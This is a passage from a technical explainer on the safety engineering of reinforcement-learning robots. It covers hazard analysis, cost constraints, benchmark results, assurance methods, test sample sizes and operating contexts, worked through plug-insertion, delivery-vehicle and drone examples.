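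To set the force limit for the plug, a developer could measure the force that seats a well-aligned plug and the force at which a misaligned one starts to damage the socket. The limit has to lie between the two. If the measurements vary so much that their ranges overlap, no single limit will work, and the developer can try separate limits for pushing along the socket's axis and across it.

The limit also depends on how the arm produces force. Many controllers behave like a spring, with

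F = k·x,

where k is the stiffness and x is the distance between the commanded position and the actual one. With k = 2,000 newtons per metre, a 1 cm command against a jammed plug builds up to 20 newtons. One ordinary action could therefore exceed the limit twofold.

Delay adds to the force in the same way. If the commanded position advances at 20 mm per second and takes 0.1 seconds to stop, it moves another 2 mm and adds 4 newtons. The arm would have to react at 6 newtons to stay under 10, which might be too little to seat the plug. At 5 mm per second, the delay adds only 1 newton, so the arm can push with up to 9 newtons before it has to react.

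The plug's safety requirements now read (all figures are illustrations):

- Force: during training and use, the plug presses on the socket with at most 10 newtons along its axis and 4 newtons across it.
- Reaction: while the plug touches the socket, the commanded position advances at no more than 5 mm per second, and it stops within 0.1 seconds once the axial force reaches 9 newtons.
- Exposure: the socket carries no more than 5 volts while the gap between plug and socket exceeds 0.5 mm.

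The last requirement applies to the wiring, not the policy. A 5-volt test signal would still show whether the circuit is closed.

### Does a learned policy have actions to analyse?

STPA requires analysts to identify control actions and the circumstances that make them unsafe. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, object that reinforcement learning spreads the control logic across a neural network, so nobody can isolate the decision behind a particular action. Checking every combination of state and action quickly becomes impractical. Imrie and colleagues add that it is hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe, because its safety depends on the sequence it belongs to. For example, a 1 cm push might start a good insertion or, after earlier pushes, break a pin.

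Hazards belong to the system and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas define them "regardless of the cause", so a plug's live pins are a hazard whether a neural network, a hand-written program or a person left them exposed. Senczyszyn and colleagues agree on this point and leave the steps that define losses, hazards and system-level constraints unchanged.

The objection also confuses an action with the reason for it. An analyst cannot see why the policy chooses a movement, but the developer decided in advance what the policy can output, so the analyst can still consider what happens if a gripper movement is too large or comes too late.

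For Imrie and colleagues' simulated delivery vehicle, a HAZOP study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, which gave the team a limit before any training. The team also limited collisions because a damaged vehicle puts the staff who retrieve it at risk. But only testing could show that the trained policy would exceed the zone limit, on average, when the vehicle started near the obstacle.

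Analysis before training can therefore establish what must not happen and which safeguards would prevent it, but it cannot predict which unsafe commands a particular policy will give, or how often. Senczyszyn and colleagues look for those commands by testing the trained policy, as they did with a simulated drone, and acknowledge that this testing may miss rare cases.

The list of hazards can be incomplete too. Mulvana and colleagues relied on peer review to show that their analysis covered enough, because the guidance they followed included no way to confirm that they had considered every relevant environmental condition. Hazards can also arise when an AI system's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use. Standard STPA doesn't usually consider these hazards, but *From Silos to Systems* (2024) extends it to cover them. For example, if a developer retrains the plug policy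 on a new socket, the old force limits may no longer protect the pins.

### What the nuclear sector has not settled

The AID team held a workshop at York for regulators, industry and academics. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave a talk there. Imrie and Stefanakos report that the workshop identified challenges common to the whole sector, and that participants broadly agreed organisations would need to work together to solve them.

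*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), by the nuclear regulator ONR, notes that nuclear sites have put little AI into operation, particularly for safety-related functions, and that there may be no recognised consensus on how to assure it. ONR worked through two proposed uses with operators including Sellafield, and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. Both used supervised learning to interpret images, so the finding doesn't directly apply to an arm that learns by trial and error.

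Deciding how often such an arm may fail is still difficult. British operators must show that they have reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard weighs risk against the effort of reducing it, but doesn't supply a failure rate for a policy. Some aerospace analyses use a table that gives a target probability for each severity of failure. The York vehicle's limit of one collision in ten missions suited a simulated example, but would be far too high for glovebox breaches.

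A strict target also takes many attempts to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most once in 100,000 attempts, a developer needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that takes about seven months of continuous running. Deliberately provoking failures is quicker and shows how the system fails, though not how often it will fail in normal use. Imrie told a nuclear industry forum in June 2025 that such tests were invaluable for building a safety argument.

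ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate while operators are still learning about a new system's risks. These measures can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If the policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 attempts and a separate guard misses one error in 100, a dangerous error gets past the guard in about one attempt in 100,000. Supporting those two rates takes roughly 3,000 attempts by the policy and 300 deliberately provoked errors to test the guard. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the policy does, which is doubtful if both depend on the same camera.

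## Turning safety requirements into constraints a learner can use

The plug's safety requirements now have numbers in them, but a learner can't act on a sentence like "at most 10 newtons". It responds only to the numbers it receives at each step. The developer therefore adds a second number alongside the reward, the cost, which records breaches. A simple cost for the plug is

cₜ = 1 if the force along the axis exceeds 10 newtons during step t, and 0 otherwise.

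The cost should never be negative. If the developer defined it as the force minus 10 newtons, ten gentle steps at 9 newtons would cancel out one at 20.

The developer then has to choose how the cost affects learning. They can penalise each breach, limit the average cost, limit the probability of a breach, or forbid breaches at every step. These options permit very different behaviour, even though an engineer might describe any of them as "limiting the force".

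### A penalty in the reward

The simplest option is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the learner maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)],

where λ is the price of one breached step. The learner will still breach the limit whenever doing so earns more than it costs.

Suppose that pressing too hard for five steps lets the robot seat the plug at step 44 instead of step 54. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, the earlier success adds about 0.07 to the return. A penalty of 0.01 per step of hard pressing removes only about 0.014, so the rough policy scores higher. A penalty of 0.1 removes 0.14, so the gentle policy scores higher. The two policies score equally at a penalty of about 0.05, but to calculate that figure the developer would need to know how much time rough handling saves, which is hard to know before training. If the penalty is very large, the learner may do best by staying away from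 the socket, because early in training many contacts end in a hard press and few end in success.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, tested one method that used the same penalty weight on every task. The cost limit was 25, but the method's average cost was 1.0 for a humanoid with a speed limit and 150.8 for a robot pushing a block past hazards.

A penalty can work if its weight is well chosen. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to squat without dropping too low. With the right penalty, it was about as safe and performed about as well as with their own constrained method. However, the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. For a drone avoiding obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable.

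### A limit on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a limit d to the decision process described at the start. The learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] − λ(E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] − d).

The policy π changes to make L larger, while the multiplier λ changes to make it smaller. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĉ and updates

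λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the plug's limit is two breached steps per attempt, the current average is six and η is 0.05, λ rises by 0.2. If the average later drops to one, λ falls by 0.05. Once λ settles, the learner faces an ordinary penalty. The advantage is that the developer chooses a limit in steps per attempt and the algorithm finds the price.

The multiplier λ reacts only after breaches have happened, so this method doesn't keep training safe. It can also overshoot, because λ keeps rising until the average reaches the limit, and by then the penalty may be so high that the policy becomes too cautious. Then λ falls and the breaches return. PID control, a standard engineering technique, dampens these swings by also reacting to how quickly the average is changing. In a comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, it reduced violations during training on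 every easy-level task where either version had any.

An average limit suits costs that add up, such as wear. It suits the York delivery vehicle less well, because that vehicle must spend no more than 20 steps of any mission in unsafe zones. If 90% of missions spend 5 steps there and 10% spend 120, the average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 120 = 16.5.

The policy satisfies an average limit of 20, although one mission in ten exceeds 20 steps by a factor of six.

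Training can encourage this pattern. If the dangerous 120-step route earns more reward than the 5-step route, the best policy under the average limit takes it as often as the limit allows, which is 15/115, or 13% of the time. In practice, learners tend to end up near the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) set an average limit of 20 on six simulated tasks, and the Lagrangian method finished with average costs between 18.5 and 20.8.

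### A limit on the probability of a breach

A developer who cares about how many attempts go wrong can limit that directly:

P(at least one breach during the attempt) ≤ δ.

For the vehicle, a breach would be a mission with more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. In the example above, the probability of a breach is 10%, so the policy would not meet a limit of 5%.

Requiring safety on average over time steps is weaker than requiring it throughout an attempt. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that a high average probability of being safe at each step is necessary but not sufficient for a safe attempt. If the plug policy is safe in 99% of its 300 steps, it could still press too hard for three steps in every attempt.

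A strict enough average limit does imply a probability limit. Let N be the number of breached steps in an attempt. Since N is at least 1 whenever there is any breach,

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If a policy averages at most 0.01 breached steps per attempt, at most 1% of its attempts contain a breach. But a policy can breach in fewer than 1% of attempts and still exceed that average limit. For example, a policy with ten breached steps in one attempt out of every 200 has a breach probability of 0.5% but averages 0.05 breached steps per attempt.

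Discounting weakens this guarantee. For the plug's 300 steps and γ of 0.97, a formula from Mestres and colleagues loosens the bound by a factor of about 1,000. A 1% limit would then guarantee nothing, because a hard press at the last step counts for only about 0.0001 after discounting. The developer can avoid this by discounting the reward but not the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes that choice explicit by giving the cost its own discount factor.

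Probability limits are also difficult to learn from. At a breach rate of 2%, 67% of 20-attempt batches contain no breach and so give the learner no sign of a problem. Mestres and colleagues found that training on the probability limit directly tended to stall. They instead limited the average of a cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the boundary.

Their method also offers some protection during training. At each update, it considers changes that should keep the policy within the limit and picks the one closest to the change that would most improve the reward. If the initial policy is safe, later policies should, with high probability, stay within the limit or close to it. This guarantee depends on accurate estimates. For 100 updates, 95% overall confidence and an error of 1 percentage point in the breach probability, just one part of their formula requires about 180,000 attempts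 per update, or two months for a single arm at 30 seconds per attempt. Their experiments didn't meet the formula's conditions, but the trained policies were safer than the theory guaranteed.

### A limit at every step

The plug's force requirement is stricter still, because it must hold at every step of training and use (cₜ = 0 with probability 1). *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits like this one, which must hold even while the robot is learning.

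In theory, an average cost limit of zero would also require the probability of a breach to be zero, because costs are never negative. But Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the Lagrangian method works poorly with this limit. The measured cost can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts low, the policy may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it stays too high.

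The developer usually has to enforce an every-step limit outside the learner, for instance with a safety filter that replaces dangerous commands. The four forms compare as follows:

| Form | During training | After successful training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | No limit on breaches | Breaches remain wherever they earn more than they cost |
| Average limit | Usually no limit on breaches | The average is within the limit, but single attempts may be far above it |
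| Probability limit | Some methods keep the breach rate near the limit, given a safe start and enough data | At most a share δ of attempts contains a breach |
| Every-step limit | No breaches, if the enforcing component works and its assumptions hold | The same, as long as that component stays in place |

### How well constrained learners perform

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safety methods and an unconstrained algorithm (PPO) on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every policy for 500 million steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode stayed below 25:

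| Method | How it treats the cost | Safe on (share of 24 tasks) | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 tasks |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 task |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 tasks |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 79% | 1 task |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy its remaining allowance | 25% | 1 task |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 tasks |
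| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost of each update | 83% | 6 tasks |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 tasks |

Some policies trained with the plain Lagrangian method, which looks safest, did almost nothing. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the ground, the method's policy had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0, so it would meet its safety requirement but fail any functional requirement.

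The gap between PPOLag and PPOPID is also smaller than it looks, because PPOPID's average cost was between 25 and 26.5 on every task it failed. The fixed penalty, by comparison, sometimes led to costs above 400. Rankings by reward also depend on tuning. Limiting each policy update more tightly raised PPOLag's reward on the easy block-pushing task from 25 to 81, well above FOCOPS's.

Final scores don't show safety violations during training, which would be real breaches on physical hardware. In the easiest speed-limit task, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all finished within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the limit itself.

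Wagner and colleagues instead measured how many episodes had no breach at all. They set the cost limit to zero and tested on *Safety Gymnasium*, an older set of simulated tasks. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. For a small robot driving to goals among many hazards, the results were:

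| Method | Average cost | Episodes without a breach | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 2.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 42 | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 17 | 79% | 0.11 |
| CPO | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 |

SB-TRPO's average safety cost of 18 is below the customary limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained a breach, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. The safer methods earned little or negative reward. On easier tasks, SB-TRPO had no breaches in 98 to 100% of episodes, but Wagner and colleagues still recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

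### From a hazard to a tested policy

Choosing a constraint is only one step between finding a hazard and trusting a policy. AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues published in July 2025, covers the whole path. It adapts an earlier York method for machine learning, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), and has six stages. At each stage, engineers collect evidence and use it to build an argument that the system is safe:

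1. Safety scoping: engineers describe the system and its surroundings, then allocate safety requirements to the learned component.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these into terms that the learning team can use.
3. Data management: they decide what experience the learner needs, judging it by relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and write plans for training, internal testing and verification.
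4. Model learning: the development team designs the reward, trains candidate policies and tests them.
5. Model verification: a separate team looks for failures, using a plan that the developers haven't seen.
6. Model deployment: engineers test the policy in the complete system and log sequences of behaviour that lead to errors.

The worked example is the simulated delivery vehicle. Its three requirements from stage 1 are SR1 (reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions), SR2 (spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones) and SR3 (collide in at most 10% of missions).

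The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the team left these requirements unchanged in stage 2, but warned the developers that SR2 and SR3 could conflict with reaching the goal because the shortest route may cross a danger zone.

The training plan placed the vehicle, goal, obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random for each episode. The policy received 48 distance readings and set the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle had enough energy for 250 steps, but training episodes could last 500 steps to give it more time to explore.

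The developers used the penalty form. The vehicle earned reward for moving closer to the goal, with an intended penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The reward doesn't include the limit of 20 steps, so the twenty-first step is penalized the same as the first, and only testing could show whether the policy stayed within the limit.

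### Errors in translation

The published reward is

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ,

where rₜ is the reward for progress. But the paper lists cₜ as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds it, so as printed, the vehicle gains 10 points for hitting the obstacle.

The actual code almost certainly had the right sign. During training, successful missions accumulated much faster than collisions, and in the 500 random verification trials the vehicle reached the goal about eleven times as often as it crashed. A learner that earned 10 points for crashing would be unlikely to behave that way.

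A similar slip appears in the verification plan. The team built a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour and used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability of each outcome, a technique known as model checking. The variable m records the state of the mission, with 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. The printed conditions are

P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 and P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1.

As printed, the requirements call for the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results match the test trials, so the team probably used the correct labels when it ran the check. With the printed labels, PRISM would have rejected the trained policy and accepted one that usually crashes.

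Both mistakes are easy to make. One person may define a cost as a negative contribution to the reward, and another may write a formula that subtracts costs. When outcomes are numbered instead of named "goal" and "collision", a swapped label looks as plausible as the correct one. The English can also be ambiguous. The original wording of SR3 rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which someone could read as a 10% chance of avoiding one.

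Developers can catch such errors with a few made-up examples before training. A recorded crash should score lower than the same drive stopped just before impact, and a model that always reaches the goal should pass the goal condition. For the plug, the developer can press on a spare socket with 12 newtons of force and confirm that the cost goes up and the reward doesn't.

### Does the evidence meet the requirements?

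The development team ran 1,000 internal tests. The verification team ran the 500 random and 250 near-obstacle trials from the start of this account, plus 5,000 more to estimate the probabilities in its model. The internal and model-checking results were:

| Requirement | Internal tests | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| SR1: reach the goal, at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| SR2: at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 17.52 on average |
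| SR3: collide in at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.8% |

(One figure must contain an error or come from a different number of trials, because 7.56% of 1,000 would be 75.6 collisions.)

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the general results met the requirements, but those results are weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the near-obstacle trials, the vehicle missed SR1 (57.6%) and SR2 (23.48 steps), so the researchers recommended returning to stage 3.

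For SR1, the question is how far the measured rate could be from the true one. A standard answer is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot training trials. For a measured rate p̂ in n trials, its endpoints are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 60.2% of 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 57.1% to 63.2%. The true rate could easily be below 60%, so the test doesn't establish SR1. The team would have needed 631 successes instead of 602. Model checking doesn't settle the matter either, since 5,000 trials still leave a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, before counting any error from simplifying the vehicle's behaviour.

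It is also uncertain whether the policy fails SR1 in the targeted trials. With 250 trials, the interval around the 57.6% success rate runs from 51% to 64%, so starting near the obstacle may not have reduced the success rate. However, a safety team can treat a requirement as unmet until someone shows that the policy meets it. By that standard, the near-obstacle collision rate of 7.6% isn't good enough for SR3 either, because its interval extends to 11.6%. The random trials do support SR3, with an upper limit of 7.7%.

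A more basic problem with SR2 is that its evidence is an average. The 15.51 steps from the random trials could mean that 74% of missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none. A wide spread is plausible because about a third of the internal test missions ended in neither success nor collision, which means the vehicle used all 250 steps and had plenty of time to sit in an unsafe zone. Collisions pull the average down, since a vehicle that crashes early has little time to enter one.

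*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) records a single yes/no result for each episode. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or if its total cost exceeds the limit. Ending an episode early can't hide a failure, because stopping before the robot reaches its goal also counts as one. The number of failures can then be used to calculate an exact upper bound on the failure rate.

The vehicle's team could apply this to SR2 by counting the missions with more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. It would first have to choose an acceptable rate, since no finite number of trials can prove that something never happens. If it chose 5%, at most 16 of the 500 random trials could exceed the 20-step limit. The team could also add a counter to its model, which doesn't track how many steps a mission has spent in danger, and let PRISM calculate the probability directly.

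### How many trials a rare event needs

If a breach has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a breach rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. At one attempt a minute, the numbers for a robot are:

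| Highest acceptable breach rate | Attempts without a breach | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about ordinary software. It suggests proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing only the rest. If the proof covers all but one case in 1,000, the failure rate among the remaining cases can be 1,000 times higher without raising the overall limit. Such a proof is harder for a plug, because nobody has an exact description of how it will behave in contact with the socket.

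Robotics tests are usually much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one prominent research team uses 50 attempts per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. That may be enough to compare two policies that differ greatly, but *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts with each policy. Fifty attempts are also far too few to support a claim about rare damage.

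The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and that the robot detects every breach. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be related through a shared setup, operator or long continuous run. Three hundred insertions into the same slightly worn socket give little evidence about a new one. If the force sensor detects only half of the hard presses, 300 attempts without a recorded breach support a limit of 2%, not 1%. If a breach occurs and the developer retrains the policy, the count starts again because the earlier attempts tested a different policy.

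The plug's force requirement can now become something a learner can use and a tester can check (the figures are illustrations):

- Cost: 1 for each step in which the force reaches 9 newtons along the axis or 3.5 across it, and 0 otherwise.
- Limit for the learner: at most 0.01 such steps per attempt on average, without discounting.
- Acceptance test, chosen in advance: 299 attempts with no such step, or 473 with at most one attempt containing any.
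- Limit at every step: 10 newtons along the axis and 4 across it, during training and use, enforced outside the policy.

The learner's thresholds are lower than the hard limits so that the policy learns to insert the plug without relying on the emergency stop. The 299 test attempts would take up to two and a half hours, plus the time to pull the plug out after each one. The result would apply only to the kinds of sockets, plugs and starting positions tested.

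## Defining where and when the skill may be used

Suppose the plug policy passes all its tests, and the factory then switches to a cheaper plug with a stiffer cable. The pin shape and the policy are unchanged, but the cable now pushes the plug sideways whenever the arm bends it. If the cable behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, bending it by 4 cm adds 2 newtons of sideways force, half of what the safety requirement allows.

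Whether the factory may still use the skill depends on the skill's operating context, the stated conditions in which the requirements apply. Here, those conditions covered the plug, the socket, the starting position, the cameras and the people nearby, but not the cable. The factory is therefore using the skill within its stated conditions, even though nobody has tested it in the current ones.

### Intended, trained, tested and met

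The conditions a developer intends can differ from those the policy trains on, those the developer tests and those the robot meets in use. For the plug, they might compare as follows:

| Condition | Intended | In training | Tested | Met in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cable, nobody near | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stiffer cable | Yes, by omission | No | No | Yes |
| Worn socket | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
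| Plug starts 4 cm off-centre | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A hand reaches in to free a jammed plug | No | No | No | Yes |

The developer should either test the stiffer cable or exclude it. The worn socket is less of a worry because wear makes insertion easier, although a loose socket might not hold the plug. Training on starts 4 cm off-centre is useful even though the limit is 3 cm, because it gives the policy some experience outside its operating context. More insertion tests won't make the skill safe around a person's hand, because training didn't teach the policy to treat fingers differently from any other obstacle. The developer has to keep hands out of the workspace or stop the arm when one enters.

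The tested envelope is the part of the operating context for which there is evidence that the skill meets its requirements. Conditions in which the robot was tested and failed are outside it. The envelope can also differ between requirements. If the robot seats every plug with the stiff cable but presses too hard, that cable is inside the envelope for seating but outside it for force.

The overall success rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99% of attempts with the original cable and 60% with the stiff one. If 5% of the test attempts use the stiff cable, the overall rate is about 97%, above the required 95%. A customer who uses the stiff cable half the time would see a rate of about 80%.

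*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a definition of a safety case as a documented argument that a system is safe for "a given application in a given operating environment". By that definition, the stiffer cable needs a new safety case even though the robot and its software are the same.

### Writing the context down

A usable context specifies what must be true before the skill starts, what must stay true while it runs, when it ends, and what people are likely to do. For the plug (again, the numbers are illustrations):

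- Before starting: the gripper holds a plug and cable of the tested models. The plug is within 3 cm of its usual position in each horizontal direction. A marker on the bench appears in its expected place in both camera images. The gate in the fence is closed.
- While running: the gate stays closed, the cable stays slack and the plug doesn't slip in the gripper.
- Ending: the plug is in, 300 steps have passed, or one of the running conditions has failed. If a condition fails, the arm stops and the socket's test voltage switches off.
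- People: a trained operator loads the plug while the arm is switched off. The operator may load the wrong plug, or open the gate to free a jammed one.

Each condition needs a check, and some checks are easy. The marker shows whether someone has moved a camera. Before the plug touches anything, the force sensor should measure little more than the plug's weight, so a sideways reading above 0.5 newtons suggests a stiff or snagged cable. A condition that nobody can check, such as "the operator is paying attention", is an assumption, and the developer should ask what happens when it is false.

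The assumptions about people need numbers, as the example of a hand in the workspace shows. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the hand travels 60 cm before the arm stops. The gate therefore has to be more than 60 cm from anything the arm can reach. A closer gate would make the operator feel safe even though a hand could reach the arm before it stopped.

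The ending conditions also need care because stopping can be dangerous even when it looks like the safest response. An arm that stops with the plug half in leaves the pins exposed just as someone reaches for them. This is harmless at the 5-volt limit from the hazard analysis, but at mains voltage, stopping would create the shock hazard that the analysis was meant to prevent.

### Building the context into training

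Developers bring the context into training in three main ways. They can choose the distribution of starting states, for instance by drawing the plug's offset at random from the permitted range. In simulation, they can vary friction, lighting, part sizes and cable stiffness between episodes, which is called domain randomisation. Finally, they can use a curriculum, which begins with easy conditions and adds harder ones as the policy improves.

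AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, judges training data by four properties, which Imrie and colleagues adapt to reinforcement learning in AMLAS-RL. For the plug, the properties come to this:

- Relevance: does the experience resemble actual use? The policy should train with the camera model, gripper and cable that the factory will use.
- Accuracy: is the experience correct? A simulated cable should push back about as hard as a real one.
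- Balance: does each kind of situation come up often enough? The policy needs enough practice with tilted plugs and jams to learn from them.
- Completeness: does the experience cover the whole context, including the corners of the starting area and the dimmest permitted light?

These properties apply to a physical training setup as well as a simulator, since both generate the states that the policy learns from.

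The York delivery vehicle shows the difficulty with balance. Its training plan placed every object uniformly at random, but the vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. If the arena were 3 m square, a random start would fall in that range less than 2% of the time, or in about nine of the 500 episodes the team first planned. Too little practice at that distance may explain the poor results, but those starts may also just be harder.

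Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If the plug's two offsets, its tilt, the lighting and the cable stiffness all vary independently, all five fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in about one of every 100,000 random episodes. A developer who cares about that combination has to set it up deliberately.

Balance and relevance conflict to some extent. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends that training data contain the same types of item as the intended use, in the same proportions. A policy trained that way would get almost no practice with rare but dangerous conditions. Adelard allows a different mix in the test data, which should represent the items of concern. For reinforcement learning, it seems better to oversample the hard cases in training as well, then report the success rate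 for each condition separately. Anyone who knows how often each condition occurs in a factory can then calculate the overall success rate to expect there.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the policy's own actions determine much of its training data. As the plug policy improves, it jams less often and so trains less on recovering from jams. The reward also affects the data by drawing the policy towards some states and away from others. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between reward design and data management for future work. In the meantime, a developer can start some episodes with the plug already jammed and record how often each condition occurs during training.

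### Testing a drone in rising wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues show how testing can turn a broad intention into a narrower operating context. Their April 2026 study used RL-STPA, which adapts the hazard analysis described earlier to learned policies. They applied it to a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest to within 0.5 m of its target, while flying no faster than 15 m/s and staying at least 0.25 m from obstacles.

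The drone learned the whole mission at once, over 20 million time steps. Senczyszyn and colleagues then divided the mission into three subtasks for testing:

1. Taking off and flying from point to point.
2. Avoiding obstacles.
3. Descending and landing.

This division makes it possible to test the policy on one part of the mission without retraining it. The published results cover obstacle avoidance. Each episode began with the drone at a fixed distance from a tree and its target on the far side. The drone succeeded if it reached the same distance beyond the tree. A separate score penalised close passes:

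penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25,

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle in metres. Passing at 20 cm costs 1 point, and contact costs 5.

The researchers first ran 20 episodes without wind, then repeated the test in stronger and stronger wind. The last column below is a 95% Wilson interval, calculated by the method used for the delivery vehicle and assuming 20 episodes at every wind speed:

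| Wind speed | Success rate | Plausible range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 84–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 84–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 76–99% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 34–74% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 22–61% |

(Senczyszyn and colleagues give the number of episodes only for calm air and 9 m/s, but all five rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 episodes.)

They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The wind limit comes from the table. The obstacle condition reflects another test, in which the drone faced a cluster of three trees in calm air and succeeded in 90% of 20 episodes.

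### What 20 episodes can support

The fall from 95% to 55% is almost certainly real. If wind made no difference, a gap that large between two sets of 20 episodes would occur less than 1% of the time. We can conclude little from the smaller differences. One failed episode separates 100% from 95%, and the ranges for 9 and 18 m/s overlap so much that we can't tell from these tests which is worse.

The evidence is weakest at the limit of 4.5 m/s, where the drone may fail nearly one flight in four. If the mission required a 95% success rate, the team would need 93 episodes with at most one failure, as for the plug. Simulated episodes take little time to run, so there is little reason to stop at 20.

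The tests also don't cover every combination of conditions. The drone flew around one tree in five wind speeds and around three trees in calm air, but no published test had three trees in wind. A list of separate limits, such as "wind up to 4.5 m/s" and "up to three trees", would therefore include combinations without evidence. Senczyszyn and colleagues avoid this mistake by restricting the obstacles as well.

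The 4.5 m/s limit also needs a defined way to measure wind, because a forecast average of 4.5 m/s can include much stronger gusts, and wind above the trees differs from wind between them. The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, which weighs 27 grams, yet it succeeded 40% of the time at 18 m/s, which is a gale. This suggests that the simulated wind may have been gentler than real wind.

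A more serious problem is that the drone came closer than 0.25 m to the tree even without wind. It didn't crash, so the episodes still counted as successes. But the hazard analysis lists a breach of the minimum separation as a hazard, and the first safety constraint is that the drone must keep that distance. The tested envelope might extend to 4.5 m/s for reaching the target, but the published results don't show any condition in which the drone reliably kept the minimum separation. This makes the conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy hard to accept.

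The researchers planned to fix both problems. They added a penalty for flying too close and a curriculum with 3 million training steps at each wind level. If that means the four windy levels in the table, the curriculum adds 12 million steps to the original 20 million. They didn't report results after retraining, so there is no evidence yet that the changes worked.

If the drone trains at exactly 4.5 and 9 m/s, good results at those speeds may not carry over to 7 m/s, so a new test should include speeds in between. It should also repeat the calm flights, because a policy that finishes its training in strong wind can get worse at flying in calm air.

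### Limits in standards and law

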